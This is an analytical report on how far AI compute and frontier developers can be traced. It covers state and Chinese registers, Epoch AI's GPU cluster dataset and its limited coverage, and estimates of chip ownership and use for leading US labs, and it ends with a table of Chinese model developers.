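A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years. A listed company need only name holders of at least 50%, and most have none. A foreign state fund that owned 10% of a company would therefore appear in the filing only if the company were privately held. For the hypothetical developer Tarn, the filing could show the countries of its head office and its investors, but not where its chips are.

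DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law doesn't specify whether the list must include owners and addresses, so the public may get only names. Developers must renew their statements every two years or whenever the information changes materially. This schedule is reasonable for a list of companies but too slow for tracking compute.

A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus other penalties and any unpaid fees. Over a year the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to register. The funding arrangement may help enforcement more, because the large developers share DIGIT's costs and so each has a financial reason to want its rivals on the list.

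Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's but add independent safety audits. The audits could provide better evidence, since the other state systems rely mainly on developers' own reports.

### Developers that New York's register would miss

The revenue test excludes some of the companies that are hardest to find in other ways. A start-up such as Safe Superintelligence could spend investors' money on a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations and still have little revenue. Starting the run would make it a frontier developer under the law, but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it released the model, but it would not have to register.

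The geographical test can cover a company headquartered elsewhere if its models are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy, so a Chinese developer that publishes open weights could arguably have to register if New Yorkers download them. The state would struggle to penalise a company with no American assets, and the developer might dispute that its model was above the threshold.

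Government laboratories are a clearer omission. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so it does not cover a model trained directly by a ministry. Whether it covers state-owned companies is uncertain. The law also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and Empire AI, the state-backed consortium that provides computing power to researchers. The register is therefore a poor source for sovereign AI programmes, including New York's.

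Large developers must send DIGIT summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could reveal to officials that a company has unreleased models, but they are exempt from public-records requests. DIGIT's annual reports, due from 2028, will give only anonymised totals for safety incidents.

### China's filings of generative AI services

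Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of the model's size. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of services that complete the process.

The regulator reported 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. The published tables list each model or service with the company that filed it, its province and the filing date. They don't include training compute, parameter counts or test results, or show whether a model was trained from scratch or adapted from an existing one.

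Most entries are not frontier models. A bank's customer assistant or a specialised medical chatbot may need a filing if the public can use it, even if its developer adapted a small model. One company can also file several services.

The list also omits some important models. A company or research institute does not need to file if it uses a model internally without offering it to the mainland public, or if it serves only foreign customers. The filings help identify the legal names of Chinese companies behind public services, but a researcher would need other evidence to decide which of them build frontier models.

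### Comparing registers with different rules

| Law | Who must file or publish | Authority | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the EU market | European Commission | List of models required, apparently not yet published |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | State emergency services office, for incident reports | Documents on company websites |
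| New York RAISE Act | Developers above both 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in revenue must register | DIGIT | List of registered developers, required from 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Service, company, province and date |

The numbers of entries in different registers are barely comparable. If New York lists six developers and China lists several hundred services, the difference comes mostly from the entry rules. Even two registers based on compute can cover different developers. A developer with a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to notify the European Commission if it sold the model in Europe, but would be below New York's threshold.

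The missing developers are also spread unevenly across countries. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and offers it in both China and Europe. The model appears in the Chinese filings, and the EU list should show that it is presumed to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the company leaves the European market before the list comes out, only the Chinese entry remains, and it does not indicate the model's scale. A count based on Western registers would therefore include Chinese developers mainly when they do business abroad, while American developers would qualify through their home market.

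Matching the registers by company name would reduce this problem. New York's filings include every name a developer uses, and China's tables identify the company behind each service, so someone compiling a count could link both to the providers of models on the EU list. Matching would still miss start-ups with little revenue and government laboratories that don't offer their models to the public.

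## The GPU cluster dataset and its partial coverage

None of these registers shows how many chips a developer has or where they are. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim collected public records of more than 500 AI supercomputers (large groups of AI chips on a single site). Epoch AI hosts the dataset and later renamed it "GPU Clusters" because many of the systems do work unrelated to AI. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but its country shares now appear in policy work as global figures.

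### Finding and filtering the systems

To enter the dataset, a system needed chips suited to AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, and, on the day it began operating, at least 1% of the performance of the leading known system. This threshold rose as the leading systems grew, from below 1,000 H100 equivalents before August 2024 to 2,000 in March 2025.

Each entry in the dataset covers one campus. The researchers considered counting any set of machines that could train a large model together as one entry, wherever the machines were, but public reports almost never describe network connections in enough detail to identify such sets. So a developer that spreads one training run over several campuses, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0, appears as several smaller systems, if at all.

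The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. These searches returned more than 20,000 websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of the systems mentioned, which gave about 2,500 candidates for the dataset after duplicates were removed. The researchers checked these by hand and added systems from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and from Epoch AI's model database. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

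Three of the search phrases named Nvidia chips and none named a Google or Chinese chip. The researchers think this only slightly increased their coverage of those Nvidia chips.

The full collection had 825 entries, but the country and ownership shares use only 470. The researchers removed:

- 99 systems below the threshold or otherwise outside the definition
- 92 possible duplicates
- 36 systems that were not clearly on a single site
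- 15 systems with a certainty grade below "Likely"
- 113 planned systems that were not yet operating in March 2025

The certainty grade describes how likely a system is to exist roughly as specified. For example, a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus is graded "Unlikely". When two entries might describe the same system, the researchers flagged the one with less information if they saw more than a 25% chance of duplication (Epoch AI's guide to the data fields gives the cut-off as 20%). This rule tends to undercount systems, since it removes an entry that has a 70% chance of being a separate system.

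Leaving out planned systems matters most for the totals. One planned campus in Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million H100e, which Epoch AI describes as a very rough estimate from the site's power capacity and completion year. That is almost 20 times the combined figure for all systems recorded as operating in the United States, China and the European Union.

### The recorded shares

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the recorded performance, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and China about 15%, a ratio of about five to one. In H100e, which also credit chips for faster 8-bit arithmetic, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000, which puts the American lead over China at nearly eight to one. The lead is probably larger in H100e partly because more of the recorded American capacity is in newer chips that run much faster at 8 bits.

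The dataset has so few systems that a single one can change the shares. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had about as much 16-bit performance as all the recorded Chinese systems combined. Without it, the American share would fall to about 70% and China's would rise to about 19%.

Companies owned less than 40% of recorded performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The remainder had mixed ownership or substantial government funding. This finding is more reliable than the country shares because the main known bias understates the company share, since governments publish more about their systems than companies do. If the dataset included half of all public capacity but only a tenth of company capacity, a recorded split of 80 to 15 would correspond to a real split of about 96 to 4.

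### How the researchers estimated their coverage

The 10–20% figure is a judgement based on several comparisons with outside estimates. The table shows the main comparisons for chips and companies, with coverage calculated from the counts. Pilz and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 20–37% for the H100 and H200.

| Chip or company | Chips in the dataset | Outside estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
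| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5–4.5 million | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 234,000 | 1.5–3 million | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | More than 4 million | Under 3% |
| Nvidia chips designed for China | 2,000 | More than 1.2 million | Under 1% |
| Meta | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 118,000 | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (H100s only) | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% |
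| ByteDance | 8,000 | 310,000 | 3% |
| Amazon, Apple and Tencent | 0 | 180,000–230,000 each | 0% |

Across all chip types, the dataset held 1.2 million of an estimated 9.6–13.1 million chips, or 9–12.5%. For eight large companies combined, coverage was 14–16%. The outside estimates of total chips are also rough. The TPU figure, for example, is based on a reported 2 million chips for 2023 and an assumption that Google made the same number in 2024.

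Some of the gaps come from the single-campus rule. DeepSeek probably owned about 30,000 H20s, Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, but the researchers left them out because they might not all be in one place. The researchers gave their coverage of Amazon as 10% in one passage and 0% in another, probably because of a 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon had announced without making clear whether it was on one campus.

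Commercial incentives explain other gaps. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicity about successful projects, whereas Google at the time used its TPUs mainly in its own data centres and had little reason to report more than a few large systems.

The researchers also checked the dataset against the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's model database. The dataset had a plausible match for about half of them, but none for the three Claude models. This comparison is partly circular, because they had used the model database to find clusters. For three of the 25 runs, they knew of the cluster only from reports about the run itself.

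The researchers found a reliable estimate of total national performance for only one country, China, where the market research firm IDC had published annual estimates of total 16-bit performance. The dataset covered between 10% and 20% of IDC's totals from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024.

That is hard to reconcile with coverage of 3% for ByteDance and none for Tencent. One explanation is that the dataset lists many Chinese systems with a performance figure but no chip type. These systems count towards the national total but are missing from the comparisons by chip and company.

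### Why the Chinese records are anonymous

Chinese announcements often omit the number and type of chips, and some combine several campuses into one total. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) also raises a concern about losing sources. It says that Chinese websites cited in public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware, and it mentions reports that greater coverage by American think tanks had made China less open.

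Epoch AI removed the names and source links of Chinese systems from the public data and rounded their figures to one significant digit. A system with 14,900 chips is listed as having 10,000, and one with 15,100 as having 20,000, so a figure can be wrong by about a third. The researchers also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, but Epoch AI may give trusted researchers access to the full data.

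The protection is reasonable, but it makes the Chinese share hard to check. Of the 482 records in the public dataset, 286 link to a source, and most of the other 196 are probably Chinese. Outsiders can check the evidence for an American cluster and correct its record, but they have to trust the dataset about Chinese clusters.

### Did China's share double between 2019 and 2022?

China's recorded share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by 2025. Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether the rise was real or resulted from the dataset's low coverage.

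During 2021, the Chinese performance in the dataset grew by about 79% while IDC's estimate of the Chinese total more than doubled, so better coverage of China cannot explain that year's increase in China's share. Missing American systems could explain it, but the researchers had no American total to test this. They also had no Chinese total for 2019 and most of 2020.

Much of the peak also comes from the decision to include Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer that was the most powerful system in the dataset in June 2021. The researchers hesitated because its processors serve mainly as general-purpose CPUs, but included it because those processors also support 16-bit arithmetic. OceanLight accounted for nearly a third of China's recorded performance at the end of 2021. Without it, China's share at the start of 2022 would have been about 31% instead of 40%.

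Changes in coverage also affect the later figures. Measured against IDC's estimates, coverage of China fell to 10% in 2023 and rose to 20% in 2024. Recorded Chinese performance grew 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's estimate grew by 74%. The researchers describe their coverage as consistently between 10% and 20%, but a rise from 10% to 20% doubles a country's apparent capacity even if its actual capacity stays the same.

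### Is the distribution representative?

The researchers believe the overall distribution is "broadly representative" despite the gaps. Their main evidence for the country shares is that coverage of China is similar to their estimate of worldwide coverage.

The range of possible coverage rates is too wide to determine the exact shares. If the dataset holds 10% of American capacity, 20% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 84% for the United States and 8% for China. If the American and Chinese coverage rates were swapped, the shares would be about 63% and 25%. The United States leads in both cases, but its capacity is about 10 times China's in the first and 2.5 times in the second.

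The researchers' checks suggest that the lower Chinese share is more accurate, since they found 20% coverage for China at the end of 2024 but only 9–12.5% for chips worldwide. This inference assumes that IDC's total is right and that chip counts are a fair guide to performance.

The dataset is good enough to show that the United States is far ahead of China, and Epoch AI's later estimate from customs records and domestic production independently supports this. The dataset is much less reliable on the size of the lead, and less reliable still on smaller countries. A single undiscovered cluster of 25,000 H100e would raise the European Union's total by half.

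### From the dataset to "ninety percent"

*The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security, opens with the claim that the United States and China together host 90% of the compute it takes to build and deploy frontier AI. The footnote cites a June 2025 page where Epoch AI presented the dataset's country shares. The 90% appears to be the sum of the two countries' shares, 75% and 15%.

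Epoch AI had dropped some of the qualifications before CNAS used the figure. In the paper, the researchers described the American share as three-quarters of the performance "in our dataset". On the page that CNAS cites, Epoch AI called it three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance". Epoch AI likewise described the private sector's share, which rose from 40% to 80%, as a share of global AI computing capacity.

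Epoch AI's page gives the shares as of May 2025, but CNAS left out that date. Its index, published in April 2026 and updated in August, still states the 90% in the present tense. If new AI computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, roughly two-thirds of the world's stock in August 2026 would have been sold after May 2025.

The description of the hardware changed as well. The dataset includes clusters used for other scientific work, and it measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 has a seventh of the H100's speed but runs trained models about as well in some cases. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s, according to the estimate the researchers used, but the analysis includes none of them. A claim based on this dataset about the power to "deploy" AI may therefore understate China's share.

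Adding the two shares together also hides the five-to-one gap between them, and the sum may be too high. The later estimate from customs records puts the two countries' share of the compute added since 2022 at 82%, which leaves 18% for everyone else instead of 10%. That is a large difference for an index of other countries' efforts to catch up.

### Retirement and replacement

Epoch AI has since marked the GPU Clusters dataset as deprecated and directs users to its AI data centers database. It gives no reason on the dataset's page, but the reason may be that web searches could find only systems that somebody had already written about. Epoch AI compiles the newer database from high-resolution satellite images, permits and public documents, which can reveal construction that a company never announced.

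Epoch AI launched the replacement, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that the hub covered 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States and would expand worldwide. The new database had better evidence for each site, but it began without the hundreds of smaller, foreign and government-owned systems in the old one. Because it covered only American sites at launch, it could not be used to update the 75% and 15% shares.

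## Who owns and who uses the US hyperscalers' chips

Besides tracking individual data centres, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, divides them among the companies that bought them, and estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. It released the three sets of estimates in 2026 as AI Chip Sales, AI Chip Owners and AI Chip Users. A secretive buyer's chips still count towards the total because the seller reports the revenue, but an error in the sales estimates carries over into the other two.

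### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, regularly publishes its revenue but not how many chips it has sold. Dividing that revenue by the average chip prices reported by analysts and the press gives an estimate. For Google's TPUs, the estimate uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales relies on a statement from Amazon for Amazon's Trainium2 chips and on outside analysts for chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

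In total, about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

The type of chip can affect an estimate of computing power more than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a new assumption in January 2026 about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% but their computing power by 36%. Without a 36% increase, the estimate for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 would be about 2.7 million H100e instead of 3.7 million. The lower figure is outside the current 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. An interval covers only the uncertainty included in the model, so a wrong assumption can leave the true figure outside it.

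The estimates also omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because Epoch AI thinks the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so the estimate of its total is probably somewhat low.

### Dividing the chips among owners

The chips Google and Amazon design are easy to assign to an owner because each company kept its own, at least until the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers.

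Nvidia discloses its biggest customers' combined share of its data-centre revenue, but it has changed which companies it counts. In mid-2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of that revenue. In the quarter ending in January 2026, "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta, accounted for slightly over half. The percentage barely changed after Nvidia added a large buyer to the group, so the original members' share must have fallen.

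Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides this revenue among individual companies, starting with analysts' estimates. Analysts attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft in 2024. Data-centre products brought in 88% of the total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21%.

The researchers used the companies' capital spending to adjust their shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending than in 2024. That seemed unlikely when Meta was investing heavily in AI, so they raised its share to about 13%. They kept Microsoft at 21% and assigned about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

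Large buyers also get discounts. If customers who make up half the market pay 10% less than everyone else, they pay 90% of the full price while the average is 95%, so they get about 6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer. The model therefore adds 3–6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts.

Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five US hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute, compared with just over 5% for all Chinese companies combined. A more precise Epoch AI calculation, published without an uncertainty interval, puts the hyperscalers' share at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI summary put it at about two-thirds.

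Google has about a quarter of the world total, an estimated 5 million H100 equivalents (90% interval: 4.25 to 5.85 million). TPUs account for about 3.7 million of these and Nvidia chips for about 1.2 million.

These figures are already old for such a fast-growing market. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of the new chips, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom.

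Outside financing makes ownership harder to define. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, had arranged an initial $35 billion for Anthropic's chips. The ownership estimates do not apply a strict legal test, and Epoch AI warns that developers or outside investors may jointly own some of the compute it attributes to a technology company.

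About a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips belongs to owners that the researchers could not list individually and grouped as "Other". Many are "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Most of those chips are probably in the "Other" category, which is not broken down by country or project.

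### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

To convert OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure into a number of chips, Epoch AI had to judge whether it covered only computing equipment or also cooling and other uses in the building. The researchers gave a 90% probability to computing equipment alone, partly because including the other uses would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. After allowing for this uncertainty, rounding and possible errors in OpenAI's figure, they estimated the computing equipment's power at 1,950 megawatts (MW), with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

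The estimate of which chips used that power is based on the assumption that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the rated speed. With 1,950 MW, OpenAI could have run about 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s, or about 2.4 million if all were GB200s. The estimated mix gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

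A second estimate is based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The researchers used these totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divided it by the hourly price of renting a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power estimate, with a wider interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power, so the near match a year later may be partly luck. The researchers prefer the power estimate because it requires fewer assumptions. Both methods estimate the compute available to OpenAI, but neither shows how much of it was idle.

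### Anthropic's power and spending disagree

The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, sent to investors. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) reported that OpenAI was presenting its larger fleet as an advantage, which gave it a reason to make Anthropic's fleet look small. Epoch AI therefore used a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

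Anthropic uses Trainium2 chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips. The model assumes that Trainium2 accounts for about half of the power and provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the other chips. The weighted average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% reduces the estimate by only 15%.

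Reported spending suggests that Anthropic had a smaller fleet. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's total, although its estimated power capacity was about 74% of OpenAI's. If both companies had bought the same amount of compute per dollar, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below the interval and well below what OpenAI's memo implies.

Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would make its annual spending low relative to its year-end capacity. It probably also pays less for compute, because TPUs and Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. The two sources may also define compute or spending differently.

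Evidence from data centres suggests that Anthropic used more than 730,000 H100e. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e that probably also served Anthropic. If both sites served only Anthropic, a total of 730,000 would leave about 60,000 H100e for the many Nvidia chips and TPUs that it rents elsewhere. A total of around 900,000 would fit this evidence and would be closer than the central estimate to the spending reports.

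Anthropic's growth rate is even less certain. The researchers had no power figure for the end of 2024, so they divided an estimated spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gave 209,000 H100e. Anthropic's estimated compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, but some of that increase may come from the change in method.

### Frontier models and advertising at Google and Meta

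The other three developers use chips that their parent companies own. The table shows the Epoch AI estimates for all five in H100e.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
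| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Capacity of its data centres |

Google DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI or less than Anthropic, depending on how Google divided its chips. Google had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. It has disclosed that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, but that half includes some DeepMind work, because businesses use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud.

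The researchers assumed that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall, which is 1.58 million H100e. They say both shares involve significant guesswork, and their interval for the overall share is 32% to 67%. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with cloud taking half, because only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini products, search, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business.

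Apart from general-purpose models, Meta uses its chips mainly for recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. The largest of these systems use the same basic design as language models and take thousands of GPUs to train. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were probably running. Meta Superintelligence Labs had an estimated 52% of that running capacity (interval 33–81%), plus about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity.

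Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Frontier AI could still have received more than half of the chips, because the core business also needs things other than AI. If 51% of total spending went to the core business, and 30% of total spending went to its non-AI needs, recommender systems would have received 21% of the total, or 30% of AI spending. Generative AI would have received the other 70% of AI spending.

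The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide, assuming installation takes three months. The rest, which a list limited to these five would miss, goes to smaller developers, cloud customers, recommender systems and other uses.

### Models on another company's cloud

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies as well as directly from the developers. Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes the chips that serve its models on other companies' clouds, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI probably excludes the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, because OpenAI did not pay for them.

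Including Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million H100e. In May 2026, Epoch AI had put the likely increase at 25% and the upper limit at 50%.

Whether to count chips in another company's cloud depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of research capacity should leave them out for both companies, because a developer may be unable to switch them to its own research. An estimate of how much compute the world uses to run each developer's models should include them for both. The published totals neither leave them out for both companies nor include them for both.

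### Chips rented to a competitor

SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres near Memphis, which originally served its own laboratory. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By mid-2026 the two sites had about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI.

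SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. The GPUs are presumably Blackwell chips, with a combined capacity of about 280,000 H100e. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, would also be renting from a competitor. If Google rents the chips on to its cloud customers, their owner, tenant and user will be three different companies.

A third, smaller deal is with Reflection AI, one of the start-ups that raised more than $1 billion before releasing a frontier model. Reflection will pay $150 million a month, which at Google's price per chip would cover about 18,000 GPUs. Rental contracts can therefore reveal a developer that would not appear in a database of released models.

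The estimates of who uses the chips stop at the end of 2025, before any of these agreements. An update would have to subtract the rented chips from SpaceXAI's total and add them to the totals of the developers using them. It would also need the date each group of chips switched users, or it could count the same chips twice.

### In-house laboratories outside the estimates

The four largest hyperscalers all build large AI models in-house, but the estimates of who uses the chips cover only Google and Meta. Nvidia and Apple also develop models.

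| Company | In-house work | In *AI Chip Users* |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind, including the Gemini models | Yes |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Yes |
| Microsoft | A division working on large-scale models | No |
| Amazon | A division working on large-scale models | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron language models and robotics models | No |
| Apple | Its own language models | No |

Epoch AI considers Google's and Meta's labs much more advanced than Microsoft's or Amazon's, and presumes they use much more compute. But it doesn't know how large Microsoft's and Amazon's efforts are, and has said they could be "quite compute-rich". Microsoft buys more Nvidia chips than any other company, so even a small share of its fleet could be a large amount of compute. If its lab used a tenth of 3 million H100e, it would have about half as much compute as SpaceXAI.

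Nvidia rents at least some of its research compute from neoclouds, so ownership figures can credit another company with chips that Nvidia designed, sold and then rented back. Epoch AI knows of no large data centres that Nvidia itself owns and runs.

Apple isn't listed by name among the owners either, so any Nvidia chips it has bought would be counted under "Other". Pilz and colleagues checked their cluster dataset against outside estimates that put Apple's total at roughly 200,000 AI chips, but that total doesn't show how many Apple uses to train models.

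Epoch AI (2026) says it covered only large US developers at launch because it knows the American industry best, and that this choice does not necessarily reflect its priorities. It believes the five developers it covered had more compute than any other developer in 2025–2026, but readers can't check this without figures for Microsoft and Amazon.

### What satellite images, permits and accounts can confirm

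Satellite images are good evidence of when a company built something. SpaceX disclosed that its sites had 1.0 GW of capacity on 31 March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January, so SpaceX's capacity was probably below 1.0 GW at the end of 2025.

Overhead images don't show who uses a data centre. Colossus 1 would look much the same before and after Anthropic took it over. The claim that Anthropic uses Amazon's Mississippi site comes from at least one industry analyst. Images also don't show which chips are inside a building. In the OpenAI calculation, the same power could support 1.3 or 2.4 million H100e, depending on which chips are installed.

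Building permits can show a site's planned size and power equipment before construction is visible from above. But a company with a permit can still delay, shrink or abandon the project, and the permit does not have to name the developer that will rent the chips.

Company accounts are most useful for totals. CoreWeave reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI used these figures to calculate the power per chip and estimate later growth. Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave's fleet implied revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

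Few companies' accounts are that specific. SpaceX combines cloud computing costs with other infrastructure costs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a category that mainly covers shared AI research but also includes legal costs and philanthropy. This suggests DeepMind's research budget is of the same order as the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, but it doesn't show how much of the money went on chips.

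Data from one site, even a well-documented one, can give a poor estimate of a company's whole fleet. Epoch AI first estimated from Project Rainier that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. After Amazon disclosed its own figure, Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 1.4 million.

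## Chinese developers and what can be checked about them

Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover five American developers, and its ownership estimates group all Chinese companies together. Anyone listing China's developers therefore has to use other records, such as publicly downloadable model files and the leaked transcript of a private meeting.

### The main developers

The table covers organisations that have trained their own large language, image or video model. The models dated 2025 or earlier are well-documented examples, and their developers have probably released newer ones.

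| Group | Developer | Model | Open weights | Best evidence on resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025) | Yes | Company filings |
| Large company | ByteDance | Doubao Seed 1.6 (2025) | No | Job postings; outside estimate of 310,000 chips |
| Large company | Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B (2025) | Yes | Company filings |
| Large company | Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 (2025) | Yes | Company filings |
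| Large company | Huawei | Pangu Ultra (2025) | No, but some other Pangu models are open | Its report of a training run on about 6,000 of its own chips |
| Large company | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | Yes | Filings for the whole company |
| Large company | Meituan | LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Unconfirmed; a 2025 version is open | Its statement that it used over 50,000 Chinese chips |
| Large company | Kuaishou | Kling 4.0 (2026), for video | No | Filings for the whole company |
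| Start-up | DeepSeek | V4 (2026) | Yes | Technical reports; a leaked transcript |
| Start-up | Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2026) | Yes, with limits on large commercial hosts | Press reports of funding and revenue |
| Start-up | Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Yes | Stock-exchange filings |
| Start-up | MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 (2025) | Yes | Stock-exchange filings |
| Start-up | StepFun | Step-3 (2025) | Yes | Press reports |
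| State institute | Beijing Academy of AI | Emu3.5 (2025) | Yes | Research papers |
| State institute | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S1 (2025) | Yes | Research papers |
| State institute | Peng Cheng Laboratory | PanGu-α (2021), with Huawei | Smaller versions only | Research paper: 2,048 Huawei chips |

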